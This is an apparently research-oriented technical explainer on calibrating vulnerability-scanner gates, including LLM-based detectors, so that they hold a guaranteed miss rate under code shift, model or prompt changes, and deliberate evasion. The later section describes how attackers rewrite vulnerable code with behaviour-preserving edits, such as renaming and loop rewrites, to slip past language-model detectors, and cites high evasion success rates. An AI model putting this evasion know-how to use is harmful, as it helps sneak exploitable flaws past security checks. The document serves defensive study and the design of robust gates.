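A guarantee that holds within finer groups would protect against more kinds of shift, and one that holds for each individual function would survive any change in the mix of functions. But the impossibility result mentioned earlier rules out a useful guarantee for each function without assumptions about the code. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

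Suppose a function x, perhaps a safe one, has practically no chance of turning up again. Suppose also that a second world is the same except that, with a tiny probability ε, the next function is x and x is vulnerable. In that world x is vulnerable whenever it appears, so a guarantee for each function requires the gate to stop x at least 95% of the time. But a calibration set of n functions from the second world contains this vulnerable x with probability at most nε, which is about 0.05% for 499 functions and an ε of one in a million. Since the calibration data almost always look the same in both worlds, the gate must stop x almost as often in the first world as in the second. This holds however small ε is, so the gate must stop x at least 95% of the time in the first world too, even if x is safe there.

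The argument applies to every x, so the gate also stops at least 95% of safe functions, as the random scorer does. Some functions in real code recur word for word, but the textbook cites an extension to inputs that are each extremely improbable.

The team can make a weaker promise, that the miss rate will be at most 5% in any group that makes up at least a tenth of vulnerable code. To do this, it calibrates for an overall miss rate of 0.5%. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 0.5% / 0.1 = 5%. This calibration requires at least 199 vulnerable functions and produces many more false alarms. For numerical predictions, the textbook proves that no method can do much better than this crude approach without making assumptions about the data.

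### Reweighting the calibration set

If a team knows how the code has changed, it can correct for the change by giving more weight to calibration functions that resemble the new code. Each function's weight is a likelihood ratio, which is how common such a function is among new vulnerable code divided by how common it was among the old. A new function with score s and weight w passes only if

(weight of calibration functions scoring s or less + w) / (total calibration weight + w) ≤ α.

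When the weights are equal, this is the original rule. The proof has the same form, except that, given the list of 500 functions without their order, the chance that the new function is a particular one on the list is proportional to that function's weight instead of being equal for all 500.

Suppose vulnerable code used to be 80% injection flaws and 20% race conditions and is now half of each. Injection flaws then get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and race conditions get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each race condition in the calibration set counts four times as much as an injection flaw. We don't know which type of flaw the new function might have, so the safe choice for its weight is the larger value, 2.5.

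This reweighting assumes that anything in the new code could also have occurred in the old code. The unfamiliar flaw type in the 22% example has an old frequency of zero, so the ratio of new to old frequency is undefined. Because none of the old functions contains that flaw, no weighting of them can reproduce its scores.

A type that was merely rare is hardly easier to handle. Suppose only one of the 499 calibration functions belongs to a type whose share of vulnerable code has risen from 1 in 499 to 20%. That function has a weight of about 100, and the others have weights of about 0.8. A new function that might be of this type also has a weight of about 100, which is about a sixth of the total before the gate counts any calibration scores. Because a sixth is more than 5%, no such function can pass.

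In practice the team has to estimate the ratios. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights give a valid guarantee for the population they describe. On the real population, coverage can fall below the guaranteed level by at most the total variation distance between the two populations. This is the earlier bound, with a smaller distance if the estimates are good.

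A team can sometimes estimate the weights from unlabelled code. The University of Pennsylvania lecture explains how to do this when only the frequencies of the labels change. For example, a scanner that flags 95% of vulnerable functions and 30% of safe ones flags 31.3% of all functions when 2% are vulnerable. If it starts flagging 56%, the vulnerable share must have risen to (0.56 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 40%, and the team can calculate that its residual risk is now 4.5%.

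The estimate is reliable only if the scanner still flags 95% of vulnerable functions and 30% of safe ones. Suppose 40% of the functions are vulnerable, but the kinds of vulnerability have also changed and the scanner now misses 22% of them. It then flags 49.2% of all functions, and the formula puts the vulnerable share at only 29.5%. This error is dangerous because each additional missed function makes the code look safer.

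The lecture also covers weights known only to lie within intervals. The method uses the least favourable weights in those intervals and keeps the guarantee, provided no weight exceeds a known limit. For changes in label frequencies, the intervals follow from standard statistics, but for covariate shift the lecture uses heuristics to set them.

A cruder scheme fixes the weights in advance, say by weighting recent code more than old code. It doesn't need ratios or even independent data. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the loss by a weighted sum of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the joint distribution of all the data changes when one calibration case is swapped with the new one, so old cases that differ a lot from new code do little harm if their weights are small. But the team has to be right that recent code is the better guide, and the uneven weights reduce the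 effective sample size. If the team has 100 vulnerable functions from each of five years and halves the weight with each year of age, the lowest α it can promise rises from 0.2% to about 0.5%.

### Preparing for the worst nearby case

A team that doesn't know how the code will change can choose a threshold that is safe for a family of possible changes. *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Zou and Liu, 2024) does this for every mixture of several source populations, which for a scanner could be five existing projects, and for every population within a chosen distance of such a mixture. At each threshold, the method takes the worst error rate among the sources, which protects against any mixture, and adds a margin for the distance.

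If distance is measured by total variation, the margin follows from the bound above. To guarantee 5% for every population within 0.03 of the old one, the team calibrates for 2%. With 499 vulnerable functions, the threshold is then the 10th-lowest score instead of the 25th, and the smallest workable calibration set grows from 19 functions to 49.

If the distance could be 0.05 or more, the team would have to calibrate for zero misses and stop everything. The unfamiliar type that made up 20% of vulnerabilities is well beyond that limit. Zou and Liu accept this restriction and say that for an arbitrary new population, only a predictor that rules nothing out can meet the guarantee. They test their method on simulated data, where they can set the distance. A software team has to guess it, because the calibration set contains no information about how different next year's code will be.

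### Adjusting the threshold as errors come in

The remaining approach makes no assumption about how the code changes. After each vulnerable function, the team moves the threshold a little: down if the function passed, and up if the gate stopped it. With step size η, the rule is

new t = old t − η × (error − α),

where the error is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. At α = 0.05, one miss lowers the threshold by as much as 19 catches raise it. If misses become more frequent than 1 in 20, the threshold falls until they no longer are.

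For scores between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that after T vulnerable functions the observed miss rate is within (1 + η)/(ηT) of α. This holds for any sequence of functions, even one an adversary chose. With η = 0.05 the margin is 21/T, so a margin of one percentage point requires 2,100 vulnerable functions whose outcome the team knows.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A gate that stopped everything for 19 days and passed everything on the 20th would have much the same average. The textbook shows that with a constant step size, the threshold never settles, even if the code stays the same. It repeatedly reaches levels at which the gate passes nearly all vulnerable code or nearly none. Steps that shrink over time can fix this when the code is stable, but they make the gate slower to respond when the code changes.

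The rule also requires prompt feedback on whether each vulnerable function passed, which is hard to get in software. A reviewer can confirm a flaw within days if the gate stops the function, but if the function passes, the team may not find out for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, was in released versions for about two years before its public disclosure in 2014.

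The delay biases the adjustment as well as slowing it, because catches are recorded on time while misses are recorded late. With η = 0.05, each recorded catch raises the threshold by 0.0025. If no misses come to light, 200 catches move it from 0.5 to 1, where nearly all code passes. To prevent this, the team would have to review a random sample of the code that passes, and at a residual risk of 0.15% they would read nearly 700 functions for each miss they found.

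## How much scanners lose on new projects, later code and machine-written code

Nobody appears to have measured how much coverage a calibrated scanner gate loses when the code changes. But several studies have tested scanners on code that differs from their training code, and most of the scanners did much worse. These results give a rough idea of the danger, but most are accuracy figures, and accuracy can fall sharply while the miss rate improves.

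### New projects and later code

The cleanest comparison of different kinds of change is in Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They assembled 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair is a vulnerable function and its patched version, so the two often differ by only a few symbols. The flaws belong to seven types of memory and resource error, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

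They trained two models to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones: CodeBERT, a small model pretrained on source code, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They kept back 845 pairs for testing, in four groups:

- 398 familiar pairs, from the same pool as the training data. For 160 of these, the training data included similar fixes.
- 178 pairs with new patterns, where the weakness type was in the training data but that kind of fix was not.
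- 148 pairs from withheld projects, such as the database PostgreSQL, which contributed nothing to training.
- 121 pairs from vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than those in the training data.

Random guessing would be right half the time on this test. Qwen2.5-Coder was right 62.7% of the time and the better version of CodeBERT 61.4%. The table breaks down the CodeBERT result. Some of its figures are calculated from the published ones. Half of each group is vulnerable, so any two of the three rates determine the third.

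| Test group | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarms on patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs and new patterns together | 64.8% | 30.4% | 40.1% |
| Withheld projects | 51.7% | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| 2024 disclosures | 57.4% | 45.5% | 39.7% |

Accuracy fell most on new projects. The paper calls the miss rate on the 2024 disclosures the highest, but its other figures imply that the rate on these withheld projects is practically the same. New projects differ in that false alarms rose as well. The accuracy gap between the two groups is less than six points, which could be chance with so few pairs, and withholding other projects might have given a different result.

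The results for whole pairs are firmer evidence that new projects are harder. CodeBERT judged both versions correctly in 39.5% of familiar pairs, 22.5% of pairs with new patterns, 19.8% of the 2024 pairs and 18.9% of pairs from withheld projects. Ievtushenko and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from two independent coin flips. However, CodeBERT usually gave both versions the same verdict, which is always wrong for one of them. Among the 2024 pairs where its verdicts differed, it was right 24 times and reversed the two versions 6 times. Among such pairs from withheld projects, it was right 28 times and reversed them 23 times, so it could hardly tell which version had the flaw.

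### Distance from the training code

Ievtushenko and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar each test function was. They took CodeBERT's numerical representation of the function, rescaled it so that a few directions would not dominate, and computed its distance from the nearest training function. They sorted the test functions into ten equal bins by distance. CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest bin to 47.9% in the farthest, while its false alarm rate on patched code rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

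A scanner can lose less accuracy on code that is farther from its training code. The 2024 disclosures lay farthest away, at an average distance of 0.705, compared with about 0.65 for withheld projects and 0.49 for familiar code. CodeBERT was nevertheless more accurate on the 2024 code than on the withheld projects. The paper's explanation is that later code drifts away from all the training examples alike, while unfamiliar macros and interfaces in a new project push patched functions towards the vulnerable examples. Withheld projects were the only group whose patched functions lay closer to the centre of the vulnerable training code than to the centre of the patched code.

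The researchers tested this idea directly with a second measure, which compared each patched function's closeness to its ten nearest vulnerable training functions with its closeness to its ten nearest patched ones. CodeBERT raised false alarms on 9.4% of functions in the tenth that were least close to vulnerable functions relative to patched ones, and on 58.8% in the tenth that were most close.

Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy also fell with distance, from 68.0% to 53.9%, but its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78, so a team monitoring confidence would have had almost no warning of the drop in accuracy.

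The miss rate varied as much with the type of flaw as with the type of shift. CodeBERT missed 23.9% of out-of-bounds writes but 44.2% of use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The two types were at nearly the same average distance, so measuring distance would do little to detect a shift in a project's flaws from one type to the other.

These figures don't show how a gate would perform in use. The only safe code in the test is patched functions, which are the hardest safe code to recognise. For long functions, the models saw only the changed lines and up to eight lines around each change, but nobody scanning new code knows where the patch will be. Each model also had only one training run.

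### Moving between datasets

Scanner performance changes much more when researchers train on one public dataset and test on another. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) did this with four scanners and four datasets. Juliet contains artificial examples, Devign contains functions labelled by hand, and BigVul and ICVul contain functions taken from security patches.

They also built a new test set, VentiVul, from 200 Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities publicly disclosed from May 2025 onwards, and checked each vulnerability and its fix by hand. Only 263 of VentiVul's 13,326 functions are vulnerable, so it resembles ordinary scanning more closely than a balanced set of pairs does.

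The table gives the miss rates of LineVul, a scanner based on CodeBERT. The last column is calculated from LineVul's accuracy and miss rate on VentiVul.

| Trained on | Juliet | Devign | BigVul | ICVul | VentiVul | False alarms on VentiVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 6% | 34% | 22% | 25% | 19% | 71% |
| Devign | 5% | 45% | 19% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| BigVul | 100% | 99% | 14% | 92% | 65% | 18% |
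| ICVul | 78% | 19% | 28% | 24% | 35% | 58% |

LineVul missed 14% of vulnerabilities on BigVul, about two thirds on VentiVul, and nearly all on the other three older datasets, so a team that tested it only on BigVul would have underestimated how many it would miss elsewhere. When LineVul was trained on Devign, its miss rate instead fell from 45% on Devign to zero on VentiVul because it flagged almost everything, while its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 3.4%. A coverage guarantee would have held on VentiVul, but the team would have had to review nearly all the code.

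The VentiVul average also combines very different results for its two projects. After training on BigVul, LineVul flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and none of the Linux ones. After training on ICVul, those figures were 50% for Chromium and 96% for Linux. The maintainers of either project would therefore have learned very little from an average miss rate, even if it was correct.

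Lu and Lagaisse also tried four open-weight language models without further training. The best setup, Mistral-Small-24B with a few worked examples in the prompt, flagged at least one vulnerable function for 46% of the vulnerabilities.

It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from differences in the code, because the datasets also differ in size, in how vulnerable functions were identified, and in their share of vulnerable functions, which ranges from 6% in BigVul to 46% in Devign. A scanner trained on data with a small share of vulnerable functions learns to flag few functions, and it may keep doing so on other datasets. Some of the misses may also be harmless functions wrongly labeled vulnerable. Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes. Ievtushenko and colleagues avoid many of them by drawing every test group from one cleaned collection, which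 may partly explain why they found smaller losses.

Scores can fall or rise on unfamiliar data. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), models trained on most public datasets did far worse on BenchVul, a hand-checked test set. *VulDec* (2026) cites one of these results as a fall from 0.70 to 0.49. But models trained on TitanVul, the 2025 paper's own dataset, scored 0.584 on held-out TitanVul code and 0.767 on BenchVul. Test sets differ in difficulty and label quality, so the gap between two scores only partly reflects the scanner.

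### Code written by language models

Very few studies have tested existing scanners on machine-written code. The most direct test, in *Data and Context Matter* (2025), used 150 vulnerable and 150 safe samples generated by Claude, which three security experts spent about 25 hours checking. It measured F1, which combines the share of vulnerable code found with the share of alarms that are correct. CodeBERT's F1 was 75.3% on recent Linux code but 17.25% on the Claude samples. Another model, UniXcoder-Base-Nine, scored 76.4% on the Linux code and 64.8% on the Claude samples.

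If these are the usual F1 scores for the vulnerable class, CodeBERT must have missed between 81% and 91% of the vulnerable Claude samples to get its score on 150 vulnerable and 150 safe samples. The same calculation allows any miss rate from 4% to 52% for UniXcoder-Base-Nine, so its F1 gives almost no information about coverage.

The test also can't show that machine authorship caused CodeBERT's failure. The Linux set had 78 vulnerable functions among 1,883, and F1 depends heavily on that proportion. The Claude samples were artificial as well as machine-written, and code a model writes for a security test may differ from code it writes when a developer asks for an ordinary feature.

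Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from public repositories, all credited to an AI tool in the commit record. They leave to future research whether scanners trained on human-written code still work on these functions. The dataset could be used to test this, but its labels come mainly from three pattern-based tools, and a function counts as vulnerable if at least two of them flag it. A scanner's miss rate on these labels would therefore partly measure its disagreement with the tools. The dataset is also uneven, with about 29% of its functions from a single repository and two thirds from one AI tool, Claude Code.

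Scanners trained on human-written code are likely to do somewhat worse on machine-written code. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found that a classifier can distinguish the two mainly by size and structure, and much less by security content. A scanner that learned to associate certain human coding habits with flaws could therefore score machine-written code differently even if the flaws were the same. The flaws may differ too. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), static analysers found command injection and hard-coded passwords or keys more often in AI-generated programs. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) suggests that, conversely, training only on AI-generated code would not prepare a scanner for human code.

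The effect on the overall miss rate depends on how much vulnerable code is machine-written. Of the commits that Farhad and Dass searched, 2.2% carried an explicit sign of AI help, and the true share is probably higher. If a scanner missed every machine-written vulnerable function, its miss rate would rise from 5% to only about 7% if 2.2% of a team's vulnerable functions were machine-written, but to 52.5% if half were.

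### When the scanner changes

A guarantee can also lapse when the team updates its scanner, even if the code stays the same. The threshold is calibrated for one scoring function. For a language model, this function includes the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the program that turns the model's answer into a number. If any of these changes, the calibration scores and the new score come from different functions, and the rank argument no longer applies.

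*PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the prompt can affect results. It tested five open-weight models, none much larger than 7 billion parameters, on 6,074 pieces of code from before and after security fixes, changing only the prompt. The first version asked a plain question, the second added worked examples, the third requested step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth requested reasoning only for complicated code. The fifth ran the fourth prompt several times and took a majority vote.

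The table gives the miss rates, with unanswered cases counted as misses.

| Model | Plain question | Examples | Step by step | Reasoning if needed | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 78% | 50% | 77% | 77% | 70% |
| Mistral | 56% | 64% | 58% | 72% | 63% |
| Gemma | 94% | 94% | 58% | 94% | 51% |
| Falcon | 52% | 46% | 46% | 78% | 78% |
| CodeLlama | 14% | 30% | 32% | 72% | 52% |

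CodeLlama's miss rate rose from 14% with the plain question to 72% with the fourth prompt. Under both prompts, about 49% of its alarms were correct, which is what random flagging would achieve when about half the code is vulnerable. The prompt changed how often CodeLlama answered "vulnerable" but did not make it better at recognising vulnerable code. For a gate, changing the prompt is therefore much like making an unannounced change to the threshold.

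No single prompt was safest for every model. The plain question gave CodeLlama its lowest miss rate, but Gemma missed 94% with the same prompt. A team that changes models therefore can't assume that its old prompt will still work.

With majority voting, the models gave no usable verdict on 55% of the code on average, often because no answer won a majority. A gate has to stop such code to keep its guarantee. This would lower the miss rates in the last column but send more than half of all code to reviewers.

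Camarato and colleagues used one version of each prompt and recorded verdicts instead of graded scores, so their figures don't show how far a calibrated gate would drift. Larger and newer models may also react less. But if the scoring function changes even slightly, the team needs a new threshold for the proof to hold.

Recalibrating after an update takes less work than recalibrating for new code because the labels on the 499 functions are still valid. The team only has to score the functions again and take the new 25th-lowest score. As before, it must choose between prompts without using those functions, and it must check that the new model did not train on them, which is a real risk if they come from public vulnerability records. A team that uses a hosted model also needs to pin the model's version, since the provider may otherwise replace the model without changing its name.

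### What accuracy leaves out

None of these studies calibrated a threshold for a chosen miss rate before testing on new code. They used the scanner's ordinary verdicts, and most summarised the results as accuracy or F1, neither of which determines coverage.

When 2% of a project's functions are vulnerable, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 50% lowers accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points if nothing else changes. If the scanner instead wrongly flags much more unfamiliar safe code but scores vulnerable code as before, accuracy may fall sharply while the miss rate stays at 5%. LineVul's results after training on Devign are close to this second case.

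A published miss rate is more useful, but it applies to only one threshold. CodeBERT missed 30.4% of vulnerable functions from known projects and earlier disclosures, and 45.9% of those from withheld projects. A gate calibrated to miss 5% would use a much lower threshold, where the increase in the miss rate could be larger or smaller than 15.5 points. The total variation bound gives only an upper limit on that increase.

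Estimating how much a calibrated 5% miss rate would rise on new code requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose the scores of vulnerable functions follow a bell curve, and new code shifts the whole curve down without changing its shape. A shift that raises CodeBERT's miss rate from 30.4% to 45.9% would then raise the calibrated 5% to about 11%. For LineVul trained on BigVul, the miss rate rises from 14% on BigVul to 65% on VentiVul, and the same shift would raise the calibrated 5% to about 43%. Real scores often cluster near 0 and 1, so these estimates could be far off, but they suggest that a team should not expect a 5% miss rate to hold on a new project.

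### The missing experiment

The direct test is to calibrate on old projects, freeze t, and count the misses on new ones. Ievtushenko and colleagues have released their data, test groups and trained models, so a small version of this test needs no new labels. Their familiar group has 238 pairs drawn at random from the same pool as the training data, whose vulnerable halves could serve as the calibration set. With α = 0.05, k is 0.05 × 239 rounded down, or 11, so t is the 11th-lowest score.

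The next step would be to count how many of the 148 vulnerable functions from withheld projects and how many of the 121 from 2024 score below t. If the guarantee carried over, we would expect at most about 7 and 6 misses, respectively. The bell-curve estimate predicts about 16 misses on the withheld projects. Because the calibration set and the test group are both small, a dozen misses could still be due to chance, so this version of the test could detect only a fairly large loss of coverage.

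A larger study would withhold many repositories in turn and report the miss rate for each, since an average can hide a project like Linux in LineVul's results. To check the procedure, it would apply the same threshold to held-out functions from the calibration projects, where the miss rate should stay near 5%. It would also include ordinary safe code to show how many extra alarms reviewers would face. Machine-written functions with hand-checked labels could form another test group. To measure the effect of a scanner update, the researchers could rescore the same test functions with a new prompt or model version, keep the old threshold t, and recount the misses.

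## Code rewritten so that the scanner passes it

Ordinary changes in a codebase can raise or lower a scanner's scores, and many leave vulnerable code above the threshold. An evader keeps only the edits that lower the score, until the code passes with the vulnerability still in it. The 5% guarantee is an average over functions drawn at random, so it gives no protection against someone who can choose among many versions of a function and submit the one with the lowest score.

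### How evasion changes the miss rate

Suppose the gate misses a share α of vulnerable functions in their original form, and an evader can get a share q of the others past it by editing them. The miss rate on the evader's code is then

α + (1 − α)q.

With α = 0.05 and q = 0.4, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 43%. The calibration is correct, and the miss rate on unedited code is still 5%.

Most vulnerable functions are honest mistakes, however. If evaders edited only a share r of them, the overall miss rate is α + r(1 − α)q:

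| Flagged functions an evader can get through (q) | Evaders edited 1% | Evaders edited 10% | Evaders edited all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| 40% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 43% |
| 87% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 88% |

A team that tracked only its overall miss rate would hardly notice rare evaders, even if the scanner passed nearly all of their code. But someone who disguises a flaw probably plans to exploit it, so the last column matters more for security than the others.

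The 87% figure is realistic. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested six detectors against deliberate evasion. For five of them, at least 87% of the vulnerabilities the detector had caught could be made to pass, compared with 44% for the sixth. These detectors gave plain verdicts, so q could be different for a gate calibrated to a 5% miss rate.

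Lowering the threshold t makes evasion harder, so α and q both fall. A team could in principle keep lowering t until the whole expression is 5%, and robust calibration is a way to find that threshold and prove that it meets the target.

### Calibrating on the lowest reachable score

The team first has to define a set of edits, such as renaming local variables. For a function x, let A(x) be the set of versions these edits can produce, including x itself, and let m(x) be the lowest score of any version in A(x). An evader can get x past the gate exactly when m(x) < t. The 43% in the example is therefore the share of vulnerable functions with m(x) < t.

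Robust calibration makes that share at most α:

1. For each of the n vulnerable calibration functions, compute m(x) instead of the ordinary score.
2. Set t to the k-th smallest of these values, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, as before.
3. Score new code in the ordinary way, and stop it if it scores t or more.

To prove that the bound holds, let X be a new vulnerable function before anyone edits it, and let X′ be the version that the evader submits. X′ belongs to A(X), so its score s(X′) cannot be lower than m(X). If X′ passes, then m(X) must also be below t. The rule for computing m is the same for every function, so if X is exchangeable with the calibration functions, m(X) is exchangeable with their lowest reachable scores. The usual rank argument then gives

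P(s(X′) < t) ≤ P(m(X) < t) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The guarantee holds even if the evader knows the scanner, the calibration set and the threshold, because s(X′) ≥ m(X) for every version the evader could pick. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for image classifiers.

They also prove a variant that moves the search from calibration to scanning. The gate keeps the ordinary threshold t and passes a submission only if every version of the code that could have been edited into it scores below t. The original is one of those versions, so the submission can pass only if the original would have passed too. This requires a search for every function scanned, whereas robust calibration searches only the 499 calibration functions, but the team can change the set of edits without recalibrating.

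Robust calibration causes more false alarms because it lowers the threshold for flagging code. Suppose the threshold is the 25th-lowest score among the vulnerable functions used for calibration. This might be 0.30 using the functions' ordinary scores, but 0.10 using the lowest score each function could get after being rewritten. If 70% of safe functions score below 0.30 but only 20% score below 0.10, robust calibration raises the false-alarm rate from 30% to 80%. Most of these alarms affect developers who haven't disguised any code.

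The proof also requires X to resemble the calibration functions before the evader edits it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who designs a new kind of flaw, or who picks the flaw that the scanner handles worst, even if they make no edits.

Computing m(x) is the main practical difficulty. If a team tries a thousand versions of a function and the lowest score is 0.15, the true minimum may still be 0.05. A search can therefore set the threshold too high, and the guarantee then covers only evaders who find scores no lower than the search did. Covering every evader requires a proven lower bound on m(x). If that bound is below the true minimum, the guarantee still holds, but the scanner raises more false alarms.

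### What robust guarantees cost for images

Nearly all the work on this problem concerns image classifiers, where the conformal method returns a set of possible labels. Making the guarantee robust makes these sets larger. For a scanner gate, larger sets mean more false alarms, and if every set contains every label, the gate stops all code.

Early methods used randomised smoothing, which averages the scores of many copies of an image with random noise added. The average changes only slowly as the image changes, so there is a provable limit to how far an attacker can move it. Jeary and colleagues report that the guarantee of the first such method, from 2021, was invalid because it ignored the error from averaging a limited number of copies. A later correction fixed the proof, but the corrected method often produced sets containing every label.

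Jeary and colleagues instead use neural network verifiers, programs that compute limits on a network's output for all inputs within a given distance of an image. They tested the method on three image collections with a coverage target of 90%. Under attack, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target on all three. The prediction sets built with verifiers met the target and were much smaller on average than those of the corrected smoothing method. Computing the limits took 0.2 to 7.2 seconds per image, depending on the network and the verifier.

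*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids this computation by building networks whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The worst score within a distance ε is then no worse than the original score shifted by a known constant, so no search is needed.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the new method's sets contained 111 labels on average, while an older smoothing method's contained all 1,000. The new method took 0.012 seconds per image and the older one took 7.9. This is a large improvement, but 111 possible labels is still a vague answer. The new method's sets also contained the true label 97.4% of the time when the target was 90%, so they were larger than the guarantee required.

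The older smoothing method in that comparison used 1,024 noisy copies of each image. A newer one, from *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (also 2025), needs only one copy. It bounds the probability that the robust set contains the true label, instead of bounding the score itself.

A team that cannot accept more alarms could keep its ordinary threshold and measure how much an attacker could gain. Massena and colleagues do this for images, using a second labelled set separate from the calibration data. Their method requires this set because they found a subtle mistake in how two earlier papers derived such bounds. Their bounds hold for all attack strengths at once. A gate using this method would have two guarantees, such as 5% for unedited code and at most 30% for code edited in specified ways.

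All these methods need a limit on how much an attacker changes the input, and a team may guess that limit wrongly. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) study what happens when the real attack strength differs from the one assumed in calibration. For a target of 90%, they ask which real strengths keep coverage between 87% and 93%. Calibrating for a stronger attack moves this range of strengths upwards but does not widen it. A team that prepares for strong evasion therefore gets higher coverage than it wanted when the evasion is weak. Their analysis assumes small attacks and a smooth model, so it applies to code at most by analogy.

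### Why the image methods transfer poorly to code

The attacks in these experiments make tiny changes, typically limited to a total distance of 0.02 over the whole image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value in one pixel by 5 steps out of 255 reaches almost the whole limit. Any image that close to the original shows the same object, so it should get the same label.

Distance between program texts does not reliably indicate whether the programs behave alike. A vulnerable function and its patched version often differ by only a few symbols, as in the pairs that Ievtushenko and colleagues collected, while two functions that behave identically may share almost no lines. A small region around a vulnerable function can therefore include the patched version and exclude most rewrites that disguise the vulnerability.

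The proofs also rely on properties that code and code models lack. The audit by Massena and colleagues assumes that the score is continuous and that every point between two inputs is also a possible input. The second assumption holds for images, which can be blended in any proportion, but not for programs. Their fast method also needs a fixed limit on how quickly the network's output can change with its input, and they note that networks based on attention generally have no such limit. CodeBERT and the large language models that teams use as scanners are all based on attention.

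Without a useful distance, the team has to consider edited versions one by one, and the number of versions multiplies with each possible edit. A function with ten local variables and 1,000 possible names for each has about 10³⁰ versions from renaming alone. A function with 20 optional edits has about a million versions. Scoring every version of 499 such calibration functions would take more than 500 million runs of the scanner.

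A complete list of behaviour-preserving edits is also impossible, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. For any program P, we can write another that runs P silently and then prints 1. This new program behaves the same as the one-line program "print 1" if and only if P stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether two programs behave the same could therefore decide whether P stops.

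A team can still calibrate for particular kinds of edit that have been proved to preserve behaviour. Including some edits that change behaviour would not damage the guarantee, because enlarging A(x) cannot raise m(x). But if A(x) contained every program, all functions would have the same lowest reachable score. The threshold would equal that score, and the gate would stop every function.

The guarantee covers only the edits on the team's list, and researchers' lists differ a lot. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) uses 11 types of edit, chosen to represent those common in earlier work. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of tests that use such edits, describes several ways of renaming alone. A gate calibrated for one list may have a much higher miss rate against an evader who uses another.

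*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) defends models of code against an adversary who can apply any sequence of k edits from a fixed list. It trains the model on code that such an adversary has changed, which made models considerably more robust in experiments on several programming languages. The training does not establish a lower limit on the score that an adversary can reach, so it does not provide a certificate. It could still help with robust calibration, because a model whose scores move less under edits needs a smaller reduction in its threshold.

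### Removing differences before scoring

For some edits, the team can avoid the search. If a program replaces all local variable names with standard ones before scanning, renaming those variables cannot change the score. Then m(x) equals the ordinary score, and ordinary calibration on the standardised code gives a guarantee that is robust to such renaming. The program can standardise comments and spacing in the same way. It cannot do this for every behaviour-preserving edit, because a program that gave all equivalent code the same standard form could decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which is impossible in general.

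Standardising code removes information the scanner may have been using, but the loss of accuracy can be small. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, replaced variable names, parameter names and text strings with neutral placeholders. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe functions passed. It fell by only 1% on average, although the models had been trained on code with its original names.

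Accuracy fell only slightly on the code with placeholders, but the models raised fewer false alarms and missed more vulnerabilities, as if the scores of all code had fallen. This shift matters more for a gate than the fall in accuracy. A threshold calibrated on code with its original names would probably miss too many vulnerabilities in code with placeholders, so the team has to standardise its calibration functions in exactly the same way as new code before computing the threshold from them.

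Changes in spacing can lower a scanner's performance even when nobody is trying to fool it. Li and colleagues trained each model with its usual formatting rules and then tested it with others. When they removed the line breaks from the test code, the performance of PDBERT, a small model that had learned to track dependencies between statements, fell by about 6.9%.

### Tests with ordinary rewriting

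Li and colleagues also tested rewrites that change the structure of code but not its behaviour, such as turning one kind of loop into another. They applied four types of edit to a test set of 23,144 C and C++ functions, changing one place at a time, producing 48,182 rewritten functions. The models' average performance fell by 1.3% to 15.8%, depending on the type of edit. The performance of UniXcoder, a small model trained to recognise different versions of the same code, fell by only 0.1%.

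Like plain accuracy, balanced accuracy doesn't determine the miss rate. A fall of 15.8 percentage points could mean that the miss rate rose by 31.6 points or not at all.

The figures are also averages over edits that were not chosen to evade the scanner, so they can understate how often an evader would succeed. Suppose each vulnerable function has five rewritten versions and the scanner misses 10% of all versions. If no function has more than one missed version, an evader who can try all five versions of each function gets half of the functions past the scanner.

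Even a result as good as UniXcoder's does not guarantee protection against evasion. Its loss of 0.1% is a net change, so some functions could have become easier to detect while others became harder, and an evader would use only the harder ones. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) describes evidence that disguising code can either worsen or improve vulnerability detection by language models.

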